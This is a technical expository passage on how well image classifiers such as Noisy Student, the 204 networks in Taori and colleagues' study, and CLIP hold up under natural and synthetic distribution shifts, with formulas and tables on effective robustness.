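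The comparison with the ordinary EfficientNet-L2 is the most useful in the paper because it separates the effect of the training method from that of network size. Noisy Student raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by 34 points and lowered the mCE at 299 pixels by 14 points. It cut clean error by a fifth, the mCE by a third and the error on ImageNet-A by two thirds, so the gains were proportionally larger on the robustness tests. By the published accuracies, corruption raised the ordinary network's error by about 19 points and the student's by about 11. These two figures are approximate because Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the networks for larger images before measuring clean accuracy but not before the corruption tests.

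Much of the improvement also comes from the network itself. Trained only on ImageNet, EfficientNet-L2 scored 49.6% on ImageNet-A, nearly five times the score of the ImageNet-only ResNeXt-101. EfficientNet-L2 is much larger, takes bigger images (800 by 800 pixels in the team's attack tests), and is less closely related to ResNet-50, which was used to filter images for ImageNet-A. The scores do not show how much each difference contributed.

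### Overlapping augmentations and adversarial attacks

In the November version, Xie and colleagues called the gains on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P surprising because they had not deliberately aimed for robustness, "e.g., via data augmentation", although they had trained the student with RandAugment, a form of data augmentation. In the final version, they dropped this phrase and added a footnote about the overlap between training augmentations and ImageNet-C. RandAugment changes brightness, contrast and sharpness, and Facebook's training had also altered brightness and contrast.

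The overlap covers only two of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions, brightness and contrast, so its direct effect has a rough upper limit. If the ordinary EfficientNet-L2 had its average corruption error of 42.5 on both, and the overlap removed all of that error, the mCE would fall by $2\times 42.5/15\approx 5.7$ points, well short of the 14.2 points between the two networks. An indirect effect is harder to rule out, because Mintun and colleagues showed that an alteration can help with a corruption it only resembles.

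Noisy Student helped much less against deliberate attacks. When the attack could make only small changes to the image, accuracy under a one-step attack rose by 11 points. Under ten steps of PGD with changes of up to 16 per pixel, it rose only from 1.1% to 4.4%. The team warned against comparing these figures with other papers', since networks that take larger images can be easier to attack. Even so, the network that set a record on the three robustness sets, misclassifying only 16% of ImageNet-A, misclassified about 96% of the attacked images.

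### Why the ImageNet-A baseline changed

The November 2019 abstract reported a much larger gain on ImageNet-A, from 16.6% to 74.2%, than the final version, which gives the previous best as 61.0%. Both baselines are Orhan's scores for the same network, Facebook's largest. Orhan reported 16.6% in the version of 2 August 2019 and replaced it with 61.0% on 9 December, four weeks after the first version of the Noisy Student paper.

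All five networks scored higher on ImageNet-A in the December version. The network trained only on ImageNet rose from 2.3% to 10.2%, and its Instagram-trained counterpart rose from 8.5% to 45.4%. Orhan's paper gives no reason for the change, but the networks were almost certainly the same, because their scores on ImageNet, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P are identical in both versions.

The photographs probably did not change either. In November, Xie and colleagues quoted ImageNet-A scores from the original preprint for ResNet-101 (4.7%), ResNet-152 (6.1%) and a narrower ResNeXt-101 (5.9%). The later supplement by Hendrycks and colleagues gives the same scores, allowing for rounding. It also gives 10.2% for the ImageNet-only 32×8d network, the same as Orhan's December figure. An error in how Orhan first ran or scored the test therefore very likely made the August scores wrong.

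Both published versions of Orhan's paper describe the usual 200-class scoring, but neither shows what went wrong. The code may have failed to apply that scoring, or it may have matched the network's outputs to the wrong classes.

A sign of the problem appeared in August, when Orhan's ImageNet-only ResNeXt-101 got less than half the score of the narrower one in the preprint. Such a gap is easy to miss when a test is new and every known score is low.

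The wrong baseline led to wrong conclusions in both papers. In August, Orhan wrote that accuracies "remain very low" and that more data of the same kind would not feasibly solve the problem. By December, Orhan reported substantial improvement and said it was unclear whether more data and larger models would be enough.

In November, Xie and colleagues wrote that new architectures and weakly labelled data had brought only "modest gains" on ImageNet-A. Their ordinary EfficientNet-L2 appeared to be three times as accurate as Facebook's network but was actually 11 points behind. Their student at the time led Facebook's network by 13 points, not 58.

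In the final version, Xie and colleagues thank Cihang Xie, Dan Hendrycks and Emin Orhan for help with "robustness evaluation". In the November version, they thank only Cihang Xie for this. The Google team was evidently in touch with Hendrycks and Orhan by the time of the final version, but it is unclear from the acknowledgement who noticed the error.

### What one strong model can show

When Hendrycks and colleagues introduced ImageNet-A, they wrote that its photographs exploit "deep flaws in current classifiers". If so, Noisy Student showed that fixing those flaws did not require a radically new kind of network. It is a convolutional network trained to classify pictures, and its 83.7% accuracy on ImageNet-A is not far below the roughly 90% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for their graduate students.

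The student differs from the ordinary EfficientNet-L2 in its 81 million extra pictures, the teacher's labels for them and the noise applied to them. It also had far more training, processing 28 unlabelled pictures for every labelled one in the last round. The control shows that these changes together improve robustness scores, but any one of them could be responsible for most of the gain. Xie and colleagues varied the noise and the amount of unlabelled data separately, but they judged the results by ImageNet accuracy, so those experiments do not show which change helped on ImageNet-A or ImageNet-C.

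Higher accuracy may itself explain part of the gain. Between the November and final versions, the team changed the training schedule but kept the same basic method and final architecture. ImageNet accuracy rose by one point, from 87.4% to 88.4%, while ImageNet-A accuracy rose by 9.5 points. A small improvement in overall accuracy can therefore produce a large gain on ImageNet-A. Judging whether Noisy Student is unusually robust for a network with 88.4% accuracy would require comparing it with other networks of similar accuracy, and in early 2020 there were hardly any.

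## Comparisons across hundreds of models

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori et al., late 2020) provided the wider comparison needed after Noisy Student's results. It evaluated 204 ImageNet networks in 213 test conditions. Other researchers had already trained and released most of these networks, so the study is largely observational.

The networks fall into three groups. There are 78 standard networks, which learned only from ImageNet's usual training set and had no special robustness training. Another 86 use a robustness intervention such as data augmentation or adversarial training, and 30 learned from far more data. (The published counts add up to 194, ten short of the total.)

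The 213 conditions are less varied than the number suggests. Most are corruptions like those in ImageNet-C at five severities, with and without saving the images as files. Taori and colleagues used only seven natural shifts, which come from five collections of images:

- ImageNetV2, the attempt to recreate the validation set.
- ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes and shares 113 classes with ImageNet.
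- ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, two sets of video frames. Each provides two tests. One uses a single "anchor" frame per video, and the other counts a network as right only if it is also right on all the similar-looking frames nearby.
- ImageNet-A.

They added ImageNet-R while the paper was under review.

### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues argue that accuracy on shifted images mixes robustness with general accuracy. In their example, one network scores 80% on ordinary images and 75% on shifted ones, and another scores 90% and 76%. The second is slightly better on the shifted images, but it loses 14 points to the shift, while the first loses five.

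Their remedy is to plot accuracy under the shift against ordinary accuracy and fit a line to the standard networks only. The line predicts how a network of a given accuracy should do under the shift. Effective robustness is the amount by which a network beats that prediction:

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is accuracy on ordinary images, $\text{acc}_2$ is accuracy under the shift, and $\beta$ is the prediction. The line is straight on a logit scale, which replaces an accuracy $p$ with $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$:

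$$\ln\frac{\beta(x)}{1-\beta(x)}=a\,\ln\frac{x}{1-x}+b$$

The fit determines $a$ and $b$. The scale stretches the region near 100%, where each further point is harder to gain. Going from 50% to 60% covers the same distance as going from 90% to about 93%.

Noisy Student scored 88.3% on ImageNet in this study. For a network of that accuracy, the line predicts a loss of 8.6 points on ImageNetV2, to 79.7%. Noisy Student lost 7.5 points and scored 80.8%. It therefore did only slightly better on this shift than its ImageNet accuracy predicts, with an effective robustness of $80.8-79.7=1.1$ points. This figure depends on extending the line, because the most accurate standard network scored only 84.7% on ImageNet.

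A network can also gain effective robustness by becoming less accurate. The best model in Recht and colleagues' study scored 83% on ImageNet and 72% on ImageNetV2. If 30% of its answers were replaced with random guesses, it would score about 58% and 50%. Their published line predicts about 44% on ImageNetV2 for a network with 58% on ImageNet, so the altered model would exceed the prediction by six percentage points.

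Taori and colleagues therefore report a second number, relative robustness. It is the accuracy under the shift with an intervention minus the accuracy of the same network without it:

$$\tau(f')=\text{acc}_2(f')-\text{acc}_2(f)$$

The sabotaged model's relative robustness is about −22 points. A useful intervention should score above zero on both measures.

Adversarial training shows why both effective and relative robustness are necessary measures. On the video tests with neighbouring frames, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust, but an average relative robustness of −8.5 and −0.7. They lost less accuracy between frames than other networks of similar accuracy, but ordinary training would still have given more correct answers.

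A reviewer of the paper complained that it did not relate effective robustness to the relative mCE. Both measures adjust for ordinary accuracy, but they rest on different assumptions about what a better classifier should achieve. Under the relative mCE, the result is neutral if the better classifier's error rises by as much as the weaker one's. Effective robustness instead derives its neutral result from a fit to standard networks, so it can be fairer to strong networks, but its values depend on which networks are in the fit.

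### What the 204 networks had in common

The line fits the standard networks almost perfectly on ImageNetV2, with an $r^2$ (the share of the variation that the line explains) of 1.00. The $r^2$ is 0.95 on both ObjectNet and the anchor frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust, and 0.83 on the anchor frames of YTBB-Robust. YTBB-Robust's classes match ImageNet's poorly, which probably explains some of the scatter.

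Robustness interventions hardly moved networks off these lines. On ImageNetV2, every network landed within about two points of the prediction. Among networks at least as accurate as ResNet-50, the main ones clearly above the line had learned from much more data:

| Network | Extra training data | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 11,000 ImageNet classes | 2.1 |
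| ResNeXt | 1 billion Instagram pictures | 1.5 |
| EfficientNet-L2 (Noisy Student) | Google's JFT collection | 1.1 |
| ResNet-101 | Google's JFT collection | −0.2 |

More training data therefore does not guarantee robustness. Two of these networks used the same Google collection, but only one gained robustness. Training on larger shares of ImageNet made networks more accurate but left them close to the line.

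Taori and colleagues also tested whether robustness to synthetic shifts predicts robustness to natural ones. Across the non-standard networks, the correlation between effective robustness on the corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 0.24. For adversarial attacks, it was −0.05. They concluded that the synthetic measures are "at most weakly predictive" of natural robustness.

That claim is too strong for some of the shifts. The correlation with corruption robustness was close to zero on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, but between 0.5 and 0.65 on the four video tests. Video frames often have motion blur and compression damage, so some overlap with ImageNet-C is unsurprising. The correlation for ImageNetV2 is also low partly because there was little variation to predict. If nearly all networks are within two points of the line, a few tenths of a point of sampling error can obscure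 much of a real relationship. The better evidence is that no intervention produced a large gain on ImageNetV2.

### Why ImageNet-A bends

A single line fits every natural test in the original seven except ImageNet-A, where the trend bends sharply at ResNet-50, as described earlier.

A simplified case shows how filtering can create such a bend. Suppose that networks differ only in strength, so that any image that fools a strong network also fools every weaker one. Let the filter network $g$ have error rate $e_g$ on the unfiltered collection and the tested network $f$ have error rate $e_f$. Then

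$$\text{score}(f)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } e_f\ge e_g\\[2pt] 1-\dfrac{e_f}{e_g} & \text{if } e_f<e_g\end{cases}$$

If the filter network gets 10% of the collection wrong, networks with errors of 15% and 12% both score zero on the images it got wrong, while a network with an error of 5% scores 50%. Better accuracy doesn't raise the score until a network matches the filter network, after which each percentage point of accuracy adds ten points. Real networks' mistakes overlap only partly, which makes this change more gradual, but Taori and colleagues measured a slope of at least eight, close to the ten in this example.

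They fitted two lines that meet at ResNet-50 to account for the bend. A reviewer asked what researchers should do if a future dataset doesn't follow a single line either. Another reviewer replied that a poor fit might be a good way to spot an interesting new test.

### The reply from the ImageNet-R team

An early version of the study, with results on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Vid-Robust, appeared in late 2019. In the 2020 ImageNet-R paper, Hendrycks and colleagues took it to imply that robustness interventions cannot help with natural shifts, and offered two counterexamples.

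On ImageNet-R, DeepAugment and AugMix together lowered ResNet-50's error by nearly 11 points. The model's error on ordinary images of the same classes barely changed, from 7.9% to 8.0%, so better general accuracy cannot explain the gain.

The other was Real Blurry Images, a set of 1,000 photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. Hendrycks and colleagues found them by searching Flickr for a class name together with the word "blurry". The set directly tests whether ImageNet-C's simulated blurs are a good substitute for real ones. The table gives plain error rates.

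| Network and training | Ordinary images (%) | Simulated blurs (%) | Real blur (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 65 | 58.7 |
| + adversarial training | 46.2 | 74 | 71.6 |
| + speckle noise | 24.2 | 62 | 56.9 |
| + style transfer | 25.4 | 61 | 56.7 |
| + self-attention (CBAM) | 22.4 | 62 | 56.5 |
| + ImageNet-21K pretraining | 22.4 | 59 | 54.8 |
| + AugMix | 22.5 | 54 | 54.4 |
| + DeepAugment | 23.3 | 55 | 54.2 |
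| + DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2 | 45 | 51.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 21.7 | 58 | 54.3 |

Without the adversarially trained network, the correlation between the two blur columns is about 0.94, so ImageNet-C ranks these networks well. But it exaggerates the differences between them, since a network that gains one point on simulated blur gains only about a third of a point on real blur.

With 1,000 photographs, each error rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so differences between 54.2% and 54.8% are within sampling error. The seven-point gain from DeepAugment and AugMix is too large to attribute to chance. Accuracy on ordinary images fell slightly, so better general accuracy can't explain the gain in robustness to blur.

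### How far the two sides disagree

By the final version of their paper, Taori and colleagues had tested the DeepAugment and AugMix networks themselves. Their results for effective robustness, in points, show the same training method on three different shifts:

| Test | ResNet-50 | ResNeXt-101 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C corruptions | 14.2 | 13.2 |
| ImageNet-R | 10.2 | 11.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | −0.1 | 0.3 |

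The 10.2-point gain for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-R is close to the 10.7-point gain in Hendrycks and colleagues' figures. The two groups agree on the ImageNet-R result, and neither disputes the ImageNetV2 result.

The two groups disagree mostly because they meant different things by a natural shift. ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet contain ordinary photographs of objects, and their differences from ImageNet are hard to name. Renditions and blurry photographs have unusual textures, and augmentation also changes texture. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested models on French storefronts and on clothes seen from new viewpoints, where texture was not the main change, and augmentation helped little or not at all. For the clothes, they concluded that only accuracy under the training conditions seemed to matter, which Taori and colleagues also found on ImageNetV2.

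Hendrycks and colleagues refuted the claim that interventions *cannot* help with natural shifts by giving two counterexamples. These do not refute the weaker claim in the final version of the other paper, that robustness to synthetic shifts often fails to carry over to natural ones. Hendrycks and colleagues also overstate their results when they call them a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks. The results validate ImageNet-C only for real blur and, to a lesser extent, for changes of style.

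Even on ImageNet-R, the correlation depends on which networks are in the sample. Taori and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.35 between effective robustness on corruptions and on ImageNet-R across all non-standard networks, but 0.76 among those with an intervention other than adversarial training. ImageNet-C is therefore a reasonable first check for robustness to renditions when comparing augmentation methods, but not when comparing networks with different training data.

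The largest gains on ImageNet-R again came from extra data, with effective robustness of up to 29.1 points. Pretraining on Instagram images cut a ResNeXt-101's ImageNet-R error from 57.5% to 24.2%, though those images may include many renditions.

### Google's study of scale and transfer

Josip Djolonga and colleagues at Google reached similar conclusions from a smaller set of 40 models, which they evaluated on the same natural shifts for *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020). They were mainly interested in transfer learning, in which a network pretrained on one dataset adapts to a new task with a little extra training. They found that increasing training set size and model size together made networks considerably more robust, and that changing the image resolution sometimes helped. They also built a synthetic dataset that varies factors such as an object's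 size and position.

Their emphasis on scale sounds more optimistic than Taori and colleagues' results, partly because the two groups measured robustness differently. Google's Big Transfer networks, from an overlapping group of researchers, are large and pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The biggest one that Taori and colleagues tested scored 85.2% on ImageNet and had an effective robustness of −0.3 points on ImageNetV2. It made fewer mistakes on the new photographs than smaller networks did, but about as many as its ImageNet accuracy predicts. That is an improvement for someone choosing a network for a product, but not for someone looking for a training method that specifically reduces the effect of a shift.

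### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) used more than 3,000 trained models and several other tasks to test whether the straight lines were peculiar to ImageNet or to modern neural networks. The paper shares three authors with the 204-network study.

The fits use a probit scale, which is much like the logit scale but is based on the normal distribution. The table gives some of them.

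| Training images | Shifted test | $R^2$ | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images) | CIFAR-10.2, a recreation of its test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | Simulated fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife camera photographs | New cameras, pretrained models | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife camera photographs | New cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

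Older methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels an image by finding similar training images, fell on the same lines as deep networks. Changing a model's size, stopping its training early or training it on as little as 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images moved it along the same line. Miller and colleagues conjectured that for shifts such as ImageNetV2, ordinary accuracy predicts shifted accuracy to within one percentage point for any model with standard training.

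If models' accuracy under a shift rises along a line with their accuracy on ordinary images, the most accurate model on ordinary images is also the most accurate under the shift. A new method then counts as improving robustness only if it gives higher accuracy under the shift than the line predicts. Miller and colleagues recommend that papers report both accuracies and show them in a scatter plot with other models.

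### A simple model that produces a line

Older theory limits how far apart the two accuracies can be, depending on how different the two distributions are. Models could scatter anywhere within those limits, so the theory gives no reason to expect them to fall along a line. Miller and colleagues therefore looked for the simplest setting in which a line appears.

Take two classes, labelled $y=-1$ and $y=1$, and let each image be a list of $d$ numbers, $x$. The images of a class form a round cloud centred on $y\mu$, with spread $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier has a list of weights $\theta$ and answers with the sign of the weighted sum $\theta^\top x$. Its accuracy is

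$$\text{acc}_D=\Phi\left(\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sigma\|\theta\|}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The probit scale undoes $\Phi$, so on that scale accuracy is just a measure of how well the weights line up with the true difference between the classes.

The shift changes the centre to $\mu'=\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta$ and the spread to $\sigma'=\gamma\sigma$. Here $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are fixed numbers and $\Delta$ is a random direction. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the prediction line above.) Putting the new values into the accuracy formula gives

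$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{D'})=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_D)+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\|\theta\|}$$

The first term is a straight line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. The second term differs from one classifier to another, but when $d$ is large, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any weights chosen without knowledge of it. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the second term is no larger than

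$$\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{d}}$$

In their simulation, Miller and colleagues set $\alpha=0.7$, $\beta=0.5$, $\gamma=1$ and $d=100{,}000$. A classifier with 97.7% accuracy before the shift should have about 91.9% after it, and one that starts at 84.1% should fall to about 75.8%. If $\sigma=1$, a given classifier's accuracy after the shift will be within 0.2 percentage points of the predicted value with 95% probability.

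In this model, classifiers fall on a line because training gives them no information about the direction of the change, and they differ only in how well they learned the original task. The proof covers only linear classifiers and data made of two round clouds, which are much simpler than photographs. In the simulation, though, nearest neighbours and another nonlinear method followed the same line.

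### Where the line breaks

The model also gives a reason to expect exceptions when someone picks $\Delta$ after looking at the classifiers, because the weights and the shift are then no longer independent. Adversarial attacks work this way, and networks with equal ordinary accuracy can differ enormously under attack. Filtering photographs with ResNet-50 is a milder case of fitting the shift to a particular network.

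Pretraining data can also contain information about the shift. On the wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different trend from models trained from scratch, perhaps because ImageNet shows animals from more viewpoints. On the satellite images, which are all taken from directly overhead, ImageNet pretraining improved accuracy on both the original and shifted data, but the models followed the same trend as those trained from scratch. OpenAI's CLIP, the subject of the next section, is the best-known network to depart from the ImageNet trend.

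A third kind of exception occurs when the shift changes the shape of the clouds. Neighbouring pixels in natural images are usually alike, so most of the variation is in broad patches of light and dark, with little in fine detail. Gaussian noise adds the same amount of variation everywhere and can swamp the fine detail. Two networks with the same ordinary accuracy may rely on that detail to different degrees and therefore differ in accuracy on noisy images.

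Miller and colleagues tested this explanation on CIFAR-10. With ordinary Gaussian noise, the line's $R^2$ was 0.44. When they gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the images, $R^2$ rose to 0.93. This is good evidence for the explanation because changing the suspected cause made the line fit much better. They could not explain why all the corruptions gave straighter lines on ImageNet-C than on its CIFAR-10 version.

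The most worrying exception is Camelyon17, in which a model has to find tumour tissue in slides from a hospital that was not in its training data, where staining and imaging differ. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. A hospital that picked a model by its ordinary accuracy could therefore end up with one that performs at chance. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the variation, but strong data augmentation reduced it.

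The line can even slope downward. Suppose most training pictures of cows have grass in the background. A classifier that relies more on grass will do better on similar pictures and worse on cows at the beach. Damien Teney and colleagues reported inverse relationships like this on several real datasets in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022). They argued that earlier comparisons had missed these relationships because of how researchers selected the models.

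*Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) compares the accuracy of 3,000 vision transformer designs on ordinary data with their accuracy on eight shifted datasets, and reports separate results for each ImageNet-C corruption. It uses Kendall's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models. This is a harsher test than $R^2$ if many designs have similar accuracy, because tiny differences can change the order even when every model is close to a line.

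*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) looks at a different ability, recognising that an image comes from outside the training data, as in ImageNet-O. Across 56 models, this ability improved with ImageNet accuracy up to the level of an ordinary ResNet-50 (rank correlation 0.38), but beyond that the two were almost unrelated (−0.08). A more accurate classifier is therefore not necessarily better at noticing unfamiliar images, even if it names shifted ones more accurately.

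### What correlation across models cannot establish

In that 2026 comparison, most models less accurate than ResNet-50 had been adversarially trained, which lowers accuracy and compresses the scores that detectors rely on. The positive correlation could therefore come largely from the training method. Any comparison of released networks has this problem, because researchers did not choose architectures, data and training methods at random. Many of the 204 networks are also closely related to ResNet-50, so they provide less independent evidence than 204 unrelated networks would.

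Training a network for one kind of robustness may not improve another, even when the two are strongly correlated across models. Keren Gu and colleagues found that accuracy on images with altered colours correlated at nearly 0.95 with robustness across video frames. Taori and colleagues tested a network trained on altered colours. It lost only one point of accuracy when they changed the colour saturation, compared with 12 for an ordinary network, but on video it lost 18 points, compared with 19 for the ordinary network. More accurate networks tend to do better on both altered colours and video, which is enough to produce a strong correlation even if neither kind of robustness causes the other.

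The same caution applies to the finding about data. Noisy Student and the ResNet-101 trained on JFT used the same collection of pictures, but they differ in size, architecture, labels and training method. Comparing them cannot show which of these differences put Noisy Student above the line and left the ResNet-101 on it. To find out, researchers have to train networks that differ in only one of these ways.

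## Experiments on training data: why CLIP scored so high

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, matched a standard ImageNet network on the ordinary test without training on ImageNet's labelled images, and it did far better on the natural test sets. But it differed from earlier networks in its training images, labels, loss function and size all at once. Researchers could not tell from the scores alone which difference mattered, so they had a strong reason to run experiments.

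### How CLIP learns and classifies

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pictures paired with text from the web. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, two networks that each turn their input into a list of numbers called a vector. According to OpenAI's *CLIP* announcement, the training task is to pick the text that belongs to a given picture from 32,768 randomly sampled texts.

Let $u_i$ be the vector for picture $i$ and $v_j$ the vector for text $j$, both scaled to length one. The loss for one picture is

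$$\mathcal{L}_i=-\log\frac{\exp(u_i^\top v_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(u_i^\top v_j/\tau)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of texts, and the constant $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes close matches from distant ones. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right text. Training therefore moves each picture's vector towards that of its own text and away from those of the others. A second term does the same from texts to pictures. Researchers call this kind of loss contrastive.

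To tell dogs from cats, a user gives the text encoder "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and CLIP chooses the text whose vector is closer to the picture's. ImageNet requires 1,000 such texts. If $t_k$ is the text for class $k$, the prediction for picture $x$ is

$$\hat{y}(x)=\arg\max_{k}\;u(x)^\top v(t_k)$$

This is zero-shot classification: the model needs the names of the classes but no labelled examples from the task.

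### CLIP and a ResNet-101 with the same ImageNet accuracy

The CLIP team compared its best model with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet. The table gives top-1 accuracy.

| Test set | ResNet-101 (%) | Zero-shot CLIP (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3 | 70.1 | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2 | 60.2 | 35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 72.3 | 39.7 |
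| ImageNet-R | 37.7 | 88.9 | 51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7 | 77.1 | 74.4 |

CLIP's smallest gain, 5.8 points on ImageNetV2, may be its most impressive. In the comparison of 204 networks, none had beaten its predicted score on that dataset by much more than two points, and no filter or unusual style helps to explain CLIP's gain.

The 74-point gain on ImageNet-A overstates CLIP's advantage over the ResNet-101, because the test consists of photographs that a ResNet-50, a very similar model, had misclassified. Google's Noisy Student had also scored higher than CLIP on ImageNet-A (83.7%), although it was much more accurate on ordinary images. ImageNet-R has only 200 classes, while ImageNet has 1,000, so CLIP's scores of 88.9% and 76.2% on the two tests don't show that it recognises drawings better than photographs.

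CLIP also scores higher on some tests because its class names can be changed. One of the video sets has a class "person", which ImageNet lacks, so an ImageNet network can only use narrower classes such as "baseball player", "bridegroom" and "scuba diver". Giving CLIP that set's own class names raised its accuracy there by 26.9 points, a gain that has little to do with how well the model handles video.

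CLIP's advantage is also largely confined to natural shifts. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP generally did no better than the corresponding standard models on the paper's other tests.

### The rival explanations

OpenAI suggested that ordinary networks "cheat", like a student who studies only past papers for an exam. A network trained on ImageNet can learn patterns that hold only in that dataset. CLIP was not trained on ImageNet, so it could not learn them this way.

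The CLIP team warned that its results did not single out training on ImageNet as the cause of the gap. Language might teach better features, since a caption contains more information about a picture than a class number does. The contrastive loss might also do so by itself. Or the cause might be CLIP's training images, which were over 300 times as numerous as ImageNet's and presumably far more varied.

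In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) set out to separate the possible explanations for CLIP's robustness. They needed images with both captions and class labels so that they could change the supervision while keeping the images the same. Much of ImageNet came from Flickr, and they used the image URLs in an old release of the database to recover the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 training images. The text contains the class name for 94% of these images.

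On this dataset, ImageNet-Captions, they trained a small CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder, and then trained the same encoder as an ordinary classifier.

| Training on ImageNet-Captions | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | Sketch (%) | ObjectNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with captions, all images | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Classifier, 30% of images | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
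| Classifier, 40% of images | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| Classifier, all images | 48.7 | 40.0 | 21.6 | 10.8 | 15.8 |

The classifier trained on all the images was far more accurate than the CLIP model, so it is fairer to compare the CLIP model with classifiers trained on 30% and 40% of them, whose ImageNet accuracies are just below and just above its own. If captions made a network robust, the CLIP model should beat both classifiers under distribution shift. It beats both only on ObjectNet, by one to three points, and is worse than both on ImageNet-Sketch.

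Half a million captions may be too few to learn from, so Fang and colleagues repeated the experiment with OpenAI's pretrained text encoder, which was trained on 400 million. ImageNet accuracy rose to as much as 38.3%, but accuracy under distribution shift rose only as much as the usual trend predicts.

Another CLIP model, trained with each caption replaced by "a photo of a" and the class name, scored 50.5% on ImageNet, slightly above the ordinary classifier. The weak result with real captions therefore came mostly from the messy text, not from the contrastive loss. This model was also no more robust than the classifier, scoring 17.4% on ImageNet-R against the classifier's 21.5%.

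Next the group removed most of the language from a dataset that does produce robust models, YFCC-15M, which has about 15 million Flickr pictures with English titles or descriptions. They started with an image encoder trained without any text by SimCLR, a contrastive method that matches altered copies of the same picture. They then searched the titles and descriptions for ImageNet class names, kept the 1.7 million pictures that matched exactly one class, and trained the encoder on those labels. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on all the pictures and text reached 37.9% and 19.9%, so labels from a simple word search worked nearly as well as the language model.

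Two more tests suggested that neither contrastive training nor the choice of prompts explained CLIP's robustness. Networks trained on ImageNet with several contrastive methods had little or no effective robustness (accuracy under shift beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts). In more than a hundred trials with different prompts for an already trained CLIP model, including some padded with random words, the prompts changed effective robustness only about as much as mixing in random guesses would.

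These experiments are strong evidence that neither language nor the contrastive loss caused CLIP's high scores. The evidence that a "more diverse" set of pictures caused them is weaker. Fang and colleagues showed that the choice of pictures matters, but YFCC differs from ImageNet in many ways, and they neither measured diversity nor changed it separately. The networks they trained on ImageNet-Captions and YFCC also scored far below CLIP's 76.2% on ImageNet.

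Released models fit the same pattern. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) compared zero-shot models trained on web collections from YFCC-15M to LAION-2B, which has two billion image-text pairs. These models were the most robust for each architecture, while CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions were not robust.

### What training on ImageNet does

YFCC and OpenAI's collection are both varied, and neither is ImageNet, so the results so far do not rule out OpenAI's explanation. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) includes an experiment that happens to bear on it. The researchers trained CLIP on about 200 million pairs from the web collection LAION-400M, then trained it again with 1.1 million ImageNet images added, each captioned "a photo of a" and its class. Accuracy rose from 62.1% to 68.7% on ImageNet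 and from 54.2% to 59.7% on ImageNetV2. It also rose slightly on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, and fell by less than a point on ObjectNet.

Seeing ImageNet during training therefore does not by itself ruin a model's robustness, but ImageNet made up less than 1% of the data in this experiment. Researchers usually fine-tune on ImageNet instead, which means they train on it last and on nothing else at that stage.

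The CLIP team adapted the model mildly to ImageNet by fitting a new final layer to its features with ImageNet's labels. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, about as much as the field had gained in three years. Accuracy on ImageNetV2 rose by 5.8 points. But it fell by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on ImageNet-R, and hardly changed on two video datasets.

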